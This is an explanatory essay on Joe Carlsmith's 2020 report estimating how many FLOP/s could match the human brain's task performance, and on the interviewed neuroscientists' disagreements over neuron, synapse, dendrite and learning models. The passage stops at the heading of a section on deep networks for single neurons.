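# Neuroscientists' disagreements in Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computational power

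## What the report estimated and how it used its experts

Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates how much computation would be enough to do what a human brain does. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organization that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people can do. He talked with more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. They disagreed, sometimes by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), about how much of a nerve cell's detail a computer model has to include.

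Carlsmith measures computation in floating point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a machine does each second. He writes 1e15 for a 1 followed by fifteen zeros. For scale, a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could do up to 1e14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do roughly 4e17 FLOP/s.

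### Enough, the minimum, and "equivalent"

Carlsmith asks whether the brain gives evidence that some number of FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, for any cognitive task a brain can perform. His examples include taking up to an hour to write code that solves a complex software problem, and up to a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. He judges performance only by inputs and outputs, and sets aside whether the computer would be conscious. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy, so his figures don't show that any particular machine could perform these tasks.

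A FLOP/s figure drawn from the brain can suggest how much computation is enough, but not the minimum needed. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You can look at one old bridge. If it is brick, you can count the bricks, and if it is steel, you can try to work out how many bricks could replace that much steel. Either way, you might conclude that 100,000 bricks is enough, but a better engineer might manage with far fewer. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that on at least some tasks the brain comes close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources, which would put the brain-based figure closer to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate that.

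Carlsmith also isn't looking for the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, although people often talk that way. Like the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge, that number is undefined until someone says what has to match. The requirement could be to match the brain's task performance alone, to match it using a method that resembles the brain's, or to match it with a system that human engineers could actually find, and these may give different numbers.

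A computer powerful enough to match the brain would also need the right software. In machine learning, training a system takes much more computation than running it afterward. Carlsmith left the question of training to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" forecasts of AI progress use his estimate as an input.

### How neurons signal

The brain contains about 1e11 neurons, the cells that do most of its signaling. A typical neuron receives signals on its dendrites, branches that lead into the cell body. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fiber called the axon. The axon's endings meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarize the size of this push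 as a single number, the synaptic weight. Experience changes these weights, which is one way the brain learns.

### The mechanistic estimate

Carlsmith tried four ways of getting from the brain to a number and put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method: work out what it would cost to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The difficulty is deciding what counts as enough detail. His approach, which he first heard from Dario Amodei, another technical adviser and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is to look at signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a neuron can matter to the brain's performance only if it changes what the neuron sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can therefore skip or summarize the rest. The budget then has three parts:

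Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signaling + learning + other signaling

Standard signaling divides again, into what happens at synapses and what happens when a neuron "decides" whether to fire.

Carlsmith bases his estimate for synapses on the number of spikes that arrive at them. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and he assumes that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives a total of 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals per second. He allows one FLOP per arrival at the low end, since adding a synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage is a single addition. He allows 100 at the high end, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time and leaves some room for complications he may have missed. The result is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

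One might expect firing decisions to be negligible next to this, because each neuron has something like 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. They aren't, because of how the counting works. The synapse budget charges only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second or less, whereas a typical neuron model recalculates the cell's state at every time-step, often a thousand times a second or more. The two factors roughly cancel. What remains is the choice of neuron model, and that choice moves the total by four orders of magnitude:

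| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 1e17 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the cell membrane. The version in the table treats the whole neuron as one compartment and ignores its shape. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations, and he argues that it can reproduce the firing patterns of much more detailed models. The computing requirements listed for both models come from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich, and Carlsmith did not check them. Carlsmith takes the middle row as a decent default and the Hodgkin-Huxley row as his ceiling, because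 he thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model probably includes more detail than is needed to match the brain's performance.

Carlsmith's estimate for learning is in the same range, from less than 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike through synapse. He bases it partly on the fact that many of the changes involved are slow. New synapses, for example, grow rarely compared with how often spikes arrive. He also draws on an analogy with machine learning, where the most common training methods take about twice as much compute per pass as running the network without changing it. He still counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the calculation.

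Electrical synapses, local electric fields, chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, and non-neuronal cells called glia also carry signals in the brain. Some of these clearly matter to what the brain does, but Carlsmith's best guess is that they wouldn't add much to an estimate that already reaches 1e17 FLOP/s. Compared with ordinary spiking, each is slower, less precisely targeted, no more common, or less clearly relevant to performance. Glia are about as numerous as neurons. If a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron, including glia would less than double the total, a small change in a range that spans four orders of magnitude.

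So the overall mechanistic range is again 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says that he started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse, then noticed that a cushion of 10 to 100 times would cover many of the complications he had come across. The range therefore doesn't reflect several separate calculations converging, and he calls his choices of "low" and "high" neither principled nor fully independent. The range is better read as the compute that would be enough to run a certain family of models than as a measurement with error bars.

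### What he concluded

The other three methods serve mostly as checks. One scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. Scaling from the retina gives 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, depending on the model of the retina, while comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex gives 1e13 to 3e17. Another is based on the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. On roughly 20 watts, the brain can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. Turning this into an upper limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that the brain does no more than one FLOP's worth of useful work with each erasure, or with the energy an erasure would take. Several of the experts, though not all, were confident of that. The last method compares the brain's internal communication with a computer's, and Carlsmith gives it little weight.

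Carlsmith concludes that a computer with the right software could "more likely than not" match the brain's performance on tasks using 1e15 FLOP/s. He puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. In his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he says he finds the reasons to think the brain's tasks need less than the mechanistic range more compelling than the reasons to think they need more.

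An appendix to the full report gives finer-grained probabilities, but for a narrower question. They concern the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model that performs the brain's tasks and also has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% |
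| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% |
| Above 1e21 | about 5% |

The median is around 1e15. The first two rows add up to only 45% for 1e15 or less. This is consistent with the headline claim of "more likely than not" because that claim covers any program, including ones that don't represent each neuron. In the bottom two rows, Carlsmith still leaves a one in four chance that a neuron-by-neuron model would need more than the top of his mechanistic range.

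### The experts and what they contributed

Carlsmith thanks 25 people for conversations about neuroscience and 8 for conversations about other fields. The neuroscience list includes Eve Marder, who studies a small circuit in the crustacean stomach; Markus Meister, who works on the retina; and Konrad Kording and Anthony Zador, whose views appear throughout the report. The other list includes the physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel. Six more neuroscientists, whom he does not name, read or commented on a late draft.

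Much of what these people said is public, because Open Philanthropy published notes on the conversations with each expert's approval. The notes are summaries rather than transcripts, so a line such as "Prof. Zador believes" is the organization's wording of a view that Zador accepted as his. The notes are much better evidence of the experts' views than an interviewer's memory, and they let readers check who said what. But approval shows only that a note represents the expert fairly. Carlsmith says he gave weight to experts' intuitions and speculations, and to factual claims he had not verified.

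Carlsmith departed from his experts on firing rates. They tended to assume that neurons fire 1 to 10 times a second, but he chose 0.1 to 1, mainly because of a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Using 10 would have raised the top of his synapse range tenfold. He stayed closer to the experts' views on learning, where Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards all favored estimates near the compute that ordinary machine-learning methods use. The estimate of one FLOP for a synapse came from Amodei, whose arguments had prompted the project, though Shaul Druckmann, a neuroscientist, also said that most people think a spike's immediate effect is fairly simple to model if one sets learning aside. Carlsmith adds that the report should not be taken to represent Amodei's views.

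### How much weight the expert evidence can bear

Carlsmith is a philosopher by training and says he is not a neuroscientist. He did not try to make his sample of experts representative. He spoke with people who had relevant expertise, were willing to talk, came recommended by another interviewee, or had some professional connection, and he thinks it plausible that this selection favored people sympathetic to lower estimates. If so, he found more agreement than exists in the field, though he does not try to say how much more.

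The views of another self-selected group imply higher estimates. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain into software), participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model of the cell's metabolism. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who reported the poll, estimated that these would require 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s respectively, so even the lower figure is above the top of Carlsmith's range. Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting the computation, since Carlsmith estimates 1e15 FLOP/s for roughly the same network of spiking neurons. Who attended the workshop may explain some of the rest, as he points out.

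Carlsmith's claims about the field as a whole are less well supported. His impression is that "a substantial fraction (maybe a majority?)" of computational neuroscientists with a positive opinion would consider the Hodgkin-Huxley model more than is needed. This leaves out those who remain agnostic, including several of his own interviewees. The impression also rests largely on remarks that are not in the published notes, and he says that very few comments of this kind are publicly documented. This may not matter much for the 1e17 ceiling on firing decisions, because the impression is only one of several reasons he gives for it. It matters more for other mechanisms, such as glia and diffusing chemicals, where he says that his guess rests primarily on a sense that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary. The supporting comments are again unpublished, so readers cannot check this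 claim about the profession, although they can look up the view of Zador, who doubts that glia matter to computation.

Many of the experts were wary of opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own. They told Carlsmith that such opinions can come from gut feeling, from the tradition a person trained in, or from wanting one's own research to be important or tractable. He never claims to have tallied the experts' views, and where he defers to experts on the physical limits, he says he did not simply go by the number of experts on each side. One project he suggests for improving on his work is collecting more standardized and representative data on what experts think.

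## The case that simple models of neurons and synapses are enough

Dong Song, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, argues most plainly for simple models. He applies the idea behind Carlsmith's mechanistic method to spikes alone, arguing that a model that reproduces a neuron's spikes can replace the neuron. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Dong Song, September 19, 2019*, Song concludes that a spiking model with a rich range of behavior is enough for human-level intelligence if the connections between neurons are also right, though he says this would be hard for him to prove.

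### How simple a neuron model can be

Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thinks that something like an integrate-and-fire model, which adds up a neuron's inputs and spikes at a threshold, is adequate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, he compares the problem to building a car from an existing one. You would copy the engine and the wheels, but you wouldn't need to match the thread count on the bolts. Similarly, he thinks a model needs to capture the timing of spikes but not the exact process that generates them.

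Many of Carlsmith's experts suspected that neuroscientists' opinions follow their research interests. Zador's opinion about dendrites carries some extra weight because it goes against his own research interests. He spent much of his PhD on the hypothesis that dendritic computation is the key difference between brains and artificial neural networks, but eventually concluded that a handful of artificial neurons could replace each biological one. Even so, he describes his views on what matters in the brain as mostly gut feeling and scientific taste.

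Song wants more detail than Zador does. He thinks linear integrate-and-fire neurons are probably not sufficient, and neither is the Izhikevich model, which Carlsmith uses as his default. Song says the same of the model behind his own memory prostheses, which have had some success in rats, monkeys and humans. A 2007 version of that model predicted spikes in part of the rat hippocampus, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy, so he evidently doesn't treat accurate prediction in one region as proof that a model could support intelligence. He thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model can be simplified because many different combinations of ion channels produce the same behavior, which suggests that fewer equations would be enough. Simulating firing decisions with a model between Izhikevich's and Hodgkin and Huxley's in complexity would take between 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

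Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo has tested simple model neurons by building a simulation, SPAUN, from about 6.5 million of them. SPAUN performs perception, pattern recognition and motor control tasks, and reproduces some physiological data, such as firing statistics. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*, he argues that this success would have been substantially less likely if the brain did these tasks through mechanisms his models leave out. That is a reasonable inference about the tasks SPAUN performs, but the human brain has some 15,000 times as many neurons, and Eliasmith says researchers are very far from being able to test what human behavior requires at full scale. His models of attention also need more neurons than seems biologically realistic, and he thinks some extra processing in the dendrites would reduce that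 number.

Markus Meister of Caltech starts with the simplest explanation and adds to it only when the evidence requires it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, he says that "point neuron" models, which ignore a cell's shape, work well for the retina. He doesn't think the retina is unusually simple, since it probably has a hundred cell types and very intricate wiring. For some cells in the cortex, he would use two point neurons, one for the cell body and one for the far end of the dendrites, which would roughly double the computation needed.

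Meister also thinks people overestimate how sophisticated human tasks are. People typing, speaking or playing the piano have a measured output of 10 to 40 bits a second. Carlsmith is not sure how to turn this into a limit on computation, because a problem with a short statement and a short answer can still take enormous work to solve. For example, factoring one number of about 800 bits took roughly 900 years of processor time. Meister grants that such problems exist but sees no evidence that human tasks resemble them.

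### What synapses and learning would cost

Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, thinks that firing decisions are "in the noise" compared with synapses, because the brain has far fewer neurons. Eliasmith agrees, and puts the difference at three or four orders of magnitude. This conflicts with Carlsmith's estimate, in which neurons need about as much computation as synapses because the model recalculates every neuron at each time-step.

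Pearlmutter could still be right if a model doesn't need to recalculate every neuron that often. Paul Christiano suggested collecting inputs over several time-steps and then calculating all the resulting spikes at once. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 1,200 FLOPs for a firing decision, enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model for a millisecond, and appears to count them only when the neuron spikes. At Carlsmith's firing rates, that comes to only 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

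Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* mentions that the chance of a spike releasing any chemical at a synapse depends on the recent history of spikes there. Pearlmutter doubts that this adds much, since a synapse probably stores very little information. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, imagines a more complex synapse, with dozens of possible states and an effect that depends on nearby chemicals and recent spikes. But he would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy.

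Pearlmutter's best guess is that learning doubles the computation required. He bases this on backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, which runs a second pass backward through the network to work out how each connection should change. Blake Richards of McGill University also favors a learning method whose computation grows, like backpropagation's, in proportion to the number of neurons and synapses. He reasons that people learn many tasks that evolution could not have prepared them for, and learn them from comparatively little data. A method that makes random changes and keeps the ones that bring rewards would take less computation, but it would need more data than people get.

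Even so, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, Richards allows about ten times the compute of a simple synapse for learning, and says the true figure could be higher or lower. He mentions the dense molecular machinery on the receiving side of a synapse, which could in principle add many orders of magnitude to the compute required. But it might only keep a single synaptic weight steady, which is hard for a living cell.

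Zador expects that a few FLOPs each time a spike passes through a synapse would be enough to model how synapses strengthen and weaken. He reaches this low estimate for learning without accepting the comparison with backpropagation. He is skeptical of proposals for how the brain might implement backpropagation, and thinks evolution wired in much of what matters for intelligence.

The table below multiplies these budgets by Carlsmith's 1e13 to 1e15 spike arrivals per second. Zador's row is his own rough calculation. It leaves out learning and covers only the cortex, with about a tenth of the brain's neurons.

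| Expert | FLOPs per spike through synapse | Resulting FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Zador | 1 | 1e13 |
| Richards | about 10 | 1e14 to 1e16 |
| Marblestone | 10 to 100 | 1e14 to 1e17 |
| Pearlmutter | about 200 | 2e15 to 2e17 |

Pearlmutter agreed that 100 FLOPs, doubled for learning, "sounded fairly reasonable," but he did not derive the figure himself. He had called 100 pessimistic if each FLOP uses full precision.

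All four estimates count operations only when a spike arrives, but learning may also require operations between spikes. Eliasmith often uses a learning rule that takes three to five operations per synapse for each update. If a model had to apply that rule to every synapse every millisecond, learning alone would take 3e17 to 5e18 FLOP/s.

### The tree-structure argument

Dendrites do more than pass signals to the cell body. When inputs arrive close together on a branch, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and a branch can produce small spikes of its own. Modelers often represent this by dividing the dendrites into subunits, each of which adds up its inputs and then applies a non-linear operation, meaning one whose output isn't proportional to its input.

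Dario Amodei argues that the branching shape of dendrites limits what this can cost. Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows one FLOP for each addition and ten for each non-linear operation, which is generous, since some of the operations in artificial networks cost less than one. Without dendrites, the neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear operation:

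1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

With ten subunits of 100 inputs each, every subunit does its own sum and its own non-linear operation. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final one:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

Each subunit adds 11 FLOPs, ten for its non-linear operation and one for adding its result at the cell body. In a tree, branches only merge on their way to the trunk, and each merger leaves fewer branches, so 1,000 inputs allow fewer than 1,000 mergers. If each subunit sits at a merger, the neuron can't have more subunits than inputs. Dendrites could then add at most about 11,000 FLOPs, 11 times as many as the original neuron needs. This assumes that each non-linear operation takes few FLOPs and that a branch doesn't apply many such operations in a row.

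Marblestone explains that activity on one branch of a dendritic tree has no fast route to a distant branch. If any synapse could quickly influence any other, the computation might grow with the square of the number of synapses, which would mean a million possible interactions for 1,000 inputs. Pearlmutter was also sympathetic to the argument, even allowing for signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, though he thought that very complicated interactions within a branch could add uncertainty. Eliasmith guessed that dendrites might double the total.

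Shaul Druckmann of Stanford was not persuaded. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019*, he calls small networks of subunits "really just a guess" about how a neuron responds to realistic inputs. A detailed model of a neuron contains very many differential equations, and for some patterns of input only a giant network could reproduce its behavior. Nobody knows how often a living neuron receives such patterns. He cites work by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a seven-layer network to imitate one detailed model neuron. Druckmann's objection is to the assumption that a sum followed by one simple operation captures what a subunit does. The dendritic tree limits the number of subunits, but it doesn't show that this assumption is correct.

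Carlsmith has a separate worry, which applies even if the subunits are as simple as Amodei supposes. The cap of 11 times is relative to a model that uses one FLOP for every input at every time-step, but Carlsmith's estimate for synapses is much lower because it counts one FLOP per spike. If 1,000 inputs each receive one spike a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, so the synapses need one FLOP per millisecond. If the model has to recalculate 100 subunits every millisecond, even at one FLOP each, the dendrites need 100 times as much computation as the synapses.

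How much this matters depends on the number of subunits. At 11 FLOPs each, 100 subunits would require 1,100 FLOPs per millisecond, about the same as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. For the whole brain, that is about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. A thousand subunits would raise the total to about 1e18. But Stephen Baccus, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, recalled estimates that around five are sufficient, which would require only about 5e15. The low estimates therefore depend more on neurons having few subunits than on the tree-structure cap.

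### How well simple models predict neurons

Attempts to predict a neuron's responses give some support to models with few subunits. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith cites, Poirazi and colleagues gave a wide variety of input patterns to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, and tried to predict its responses with small artificial networks. A one-layer network, which treats the neuron as a single point, explained 82% of the variance. A two-layer network, which adds a layer of dendritic subunits, explained 94%. Dendrites therefore affected the neuron's responses, but one extra layer captured most of their effect. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues used more lifelike inputs on another detailed model and reached over 90% accuracy with a single non-linear operation for all the dendrites together.

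But in both studies, one model is predicting another. Druckmann doubts that the detailed models are themselves adequate, because they greatly simplify how calcium moves around the cell. He also notes that inputs in a living brain may arrive in clusters, which set off stronger non-linear effects than random inputs do. Tests on random inputs could make neurons look easier to model than they are.

Predictions of real pyramidal cells have been less accurate. In one review that Carlsmith lists, simplified models predicted between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes (some aren't predictable, because a real cell doesn't respond identically each time). The cells were in a dish, and the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. Eliasmith is somewhat encouraged by modeling contests in which simple models beat complex ones, partly because they have fewer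 parameters to overfit. Druckmann describes one competition whose organizers assumed that inputs arrive at random and that dendrites just add them up. He agrees that simple models are probably fine if those assumptions are true, but the assumptions are in dispute.

The retina is a more realistic test, since researchers can show it natural scenes and record the spikes it sends to the brain. Meister says current models explain something like 80% of the variance in its responses. Carlsmith lists a 2016 talk in which Meister reported an 80% correlation between a model's output and the real response, while repeated recordings of the real response correlated with each other at 85 to 90%. (This is a different figure from the 80% of variance, since a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to only 64% of the variance.) Measured by correlation, the model came close to the limit set by the retina's own variability.

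It is still hard to say how important the unpredicted activity is. Baccus pointed out that such scores don't reflect what a signal means to the animal. A model could predict most of the retina's activity but miss the part that signals a tiger in the bushes.

### The crab's stomach and the rest of the brain

Very few circuits allow researchers to check whether a model reproduces everything the circuit does. One is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives, which produces the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Eve Marder of Brandeis University and her colleagues have reproduced these rhythms with models that treat each neuron as a single compartment. In 2004 Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm.

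These are Hodgkin-Huxley-type models, though, so they are simple only compared with models that include the cell's branches. The crab's rhythms are better evidence for Carlsmith's ceiling of 1e17 FLOP/s than for Zador's integrate-and-fire neurons. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate the rhythms without modeling neurons, but says he isn't sure about the details.

Marder's reservation, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020*, is that most computational models fail to capture how biological circuits move smoothly from one mode of operation to another, as an animal does when it speeds up from a walk to a run. If a neuron has eight kinds of ion channel and you model it with only three, the model's behavior will jump abruptly at certain points. One hypothesis is that neurons have so many overlapping channels because the overlap keeps these transitions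 smooth. If so, the redundancy that Song would like to simplify away may have a function.

Marblestone draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same circuit. Different chemical signals put it into different states, but within any one state its fast activity is fairly easy to understand, and he suggests that the whole brain may be like that. A modeler could then compute the fast activity and adjust it occasionally for slower changes. Marder replies that this works only while the circuit stays the same, and that on slower timescales it is always changing. She doesn't say how many FLOP/s her objection would add. An eight-channel neuron needs more equations than a three-channel one, which on its own might multiply the required compute by a few times. The effect of her broader point, that fast and slow processes constantly affect each other, is much harder to estimate in FLOP/s.

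The retina and the crab's stomach may also be misleading examples, because researchers work on the circuits they can make progress on. If simple models have failed elsewhere because the neurons there do something more complex, these successes are weak evidence about the rest of the brain. Marblestone thinks it's more likely that neuroscientists have succeeded at the edges of the nervous system because they can control the inputs or measure the outputs there. Difficulty with measurement may also explain why they still can't simulate a roundworm with 302 neurons.

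That answers the claim that the failures point to hidden complexity, but simple models remain mostly untested in the deeper parts of the brain. As Marder says, researchers who don't know what a circuit is for can't tell whether a simplification has removed something essential. The tasks they give laboratory animals don't help much either. According to Druckmann, many only require choosing between two responses, which a few highly simplified neurons can do, as can models that look nothing like neurons.

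The popularity of simple models among neuroscientists is weak evidence that they are enough. Song guesses that most of his colleagues, if they had to vote, would choose spiking neurons as the most relevant level for reproducing most brain function. Druckmann expects that a large majority of neuroscientists who work outside the early sensory systems would say that understanding the brain's computation doesn't require detailed models. But he thinks the field moved away from detailed models because they need data that nobody can yet collect, and he knows of no result that definitively shows the details average out.

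Druckmann would nevertheless be "extremely surprised" if working models of human intelligence contained large amounts of biophysical detail. He expects them to look like giant networks of simple artificial neurons, because engineers don't face the constraints that shaped the brain, which had to grow from genetic instructions and fit through the birth canal. He does not say how many artificial neurons this would take, so someone could agree that the units will be simple and still expect the total computation to be far above Carlsmith's range.

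## The case that neurons and synapses need far more computation

Most of the experts who doubt the low estimates say that nobody yet knows which details a model can leave out, and few defend a high estimate. Erik De Schutter, who models neurons at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, thinks neuroscientists can't currently place any limit on the biological detail that might matter to the brain's performance. He says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* that many common simplifications lack solid scientific foundations and are closer to "the way we do things."

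### What researchers can't yet measure

De Schutter's main reason is that no one can reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes. An experimenter would have to know when each synapse on the cell receives a spike, and imaging can't capture every synapse on a large neuron. Another technique uses a laser to release a neurotransmitter at chosen points on a dendrite, but the beam has to move between points, so it can't activate them simultaneously. The technique also works only for inputs that excite the cell. And no one knows what pattern of inputs a living brain would supply.

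Better measurements might not be enough. Carlsmith cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502 microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter anything in the chip, the methods revealed structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

De Schutter also expects the brain to be complicated because it evolved. If each protein or channel had a unique function, a single mutation could make the whole system fail, so evolution favors parts whose functions overlap. This explains why brains contain so much machinery, but a computer model doesn't have to survive mutations and might not need the overlap. Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, rejects the idea that the units are simple underneath and complicated only for robustness. In Open Philanthropy's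 *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, he says he can now imagine a single cell doing several orders of magnitude more computation than he could have imagined 20 years earlier.

Stephen Larson puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to simplify. He co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, he says no model had yet captured even half the behavior of the worm's nervous system, although it has only 302 neurons. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forward. Researchers have to retrain the network to make the worm crawl backward, and even then they can't tell whether it reverses as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons.

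The worm is weak evidence for high FLOP/s, though. At the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, all 302 neurons would need about 4e8 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one V100 can do, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the failure. Larson attributes it partly to measurement, and he thinks the worm's neurons may not do very much computation that matters to its behavior. OpenWorm also sets a harder test than Carlsmith does, because its simulated worm has to match the real one internally as well as in its behavior.

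De Schutter doesn't fully side with the high estimates either, since he thinks engineers could probably build AI systems that have very little to do with how the brain works.

### Where the extra computation could come from

One way to reach a higher figure is to count differently. Carlsmith's synapse budget charges nothing while a synapse waits for a spike, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time-step. With steps of one millisecond, the starting figure becomes:

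1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second

At one FLOP per update, this matches or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. At his higher allowance of 100 FLOPs, it comes to 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Some experts count this way by default, including Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain simulation project in Switzerland. But Carlsmith points to a 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that updated neurons at every step and synapses only when a spike arrived. Recalculating a value that hasn't changed is unnecessary, so the higher figure is a better estimate of the compute used by one kind of simulation than of the compute the brain's tasks need. The extra updates would be necessary if something important happens at synapses between spikes, as it does in some theories of learning.

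Jonas says that a neuron with active dendrites, which produce their own spikes, could conceivably need one to five orders of magnitude more computation than one that only sums its inputs. If the summing takes 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s, the total could be from 1e14 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Jonas doesn't offer this as a best guess. He expects error bars of about ten orders of magnitude on any such estimate, and he thinks it reasonable to expect that simplified models of dendrites exist. He has heard arguments that dendrites change very little with experience and mostly apply random transformations to their inputs.

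Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects that experience changes much more in the brain than just the synapses. To learn, the brain has to work out how a change at a synapse would affect the neuron's firing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, he argues that the same calculation applies to ion channels, the pores that let current through the cell membrane. If the brain can signal to a synapse how to improve, it can signal to the channels just as easily, so he thinks it adjusts both. Neurons have many more ion channels than synapses, and the channels affect how synapses interact.

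Kording's hunch is that a model has to divide each neuron into pieces about a hundredth of a millimeter long, which means hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments. If each compartment took as much computation as a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the brain would need roughly 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s. Kording's high-end estimate is also 1e20, which assumes that each neuron is equivalent to a three-layer network that trains itself internally. There is little direct evidence that the brain adjusts ion channels in this way, because current techniques are very bad at measuring such changes.

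He doesn't commit to the high figure. Counting spikes gives him an estimate of 1e15. He also considers the possibility that 2019 hardware was already enough, because about half of the brain's hardware goes to vision and computers can do much of the work of vision with modest resources. He says it's unclear where the brain falls between these estimates.

Eve Marder says that fast and slow processes constantly affect each other, which could also raise the estimate. A chemical that binds to a receptor may change a neuron's ion channels 200 milliseconds later, while other changes take minutes or hours. Marder told Open Philanthropy that older computers made it necessary to separate the two, and that this separation became an ingrained belief in the field.

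How much this would add depends on whether the slow processes are in neurons or synapses. About thirty chemicals modulate Marder's crab circuit. If a model included thirty slow variables for every neuron in the human brain and used ten FLOPs on each variable every millisecond, that would add 3e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range. If every synapse needed thirty such variables, they would add 3e19 to 3e20 FLOP/s. Marder says she doesn't think about biology in terms of a neuron's computational power.

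Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, doubts that there is one correct description of the brain's computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019*, she says that different models will reproduce different behavior, with different margins of error. A modeler has to specify which inputs and outputs matter, and how the model should produce the outputs, before anyone can say which details are important. Carlsmith's focus on task performance partly answers this objection, but he leaves the tasks loosely defined.

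Cao adds that engineers shield a transistor's state from physical disturbances, whereas the brain uses its own chemistry. Interactions between proteins are "free" for the brain, but simulating them can take a computer a lot of computation. Even so, she thinks a model containing only the dynamics that matter to some set of cognitive tasks might need little computation, though it is difficult to find out which dynamics those are.

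### A deep network for one neuron

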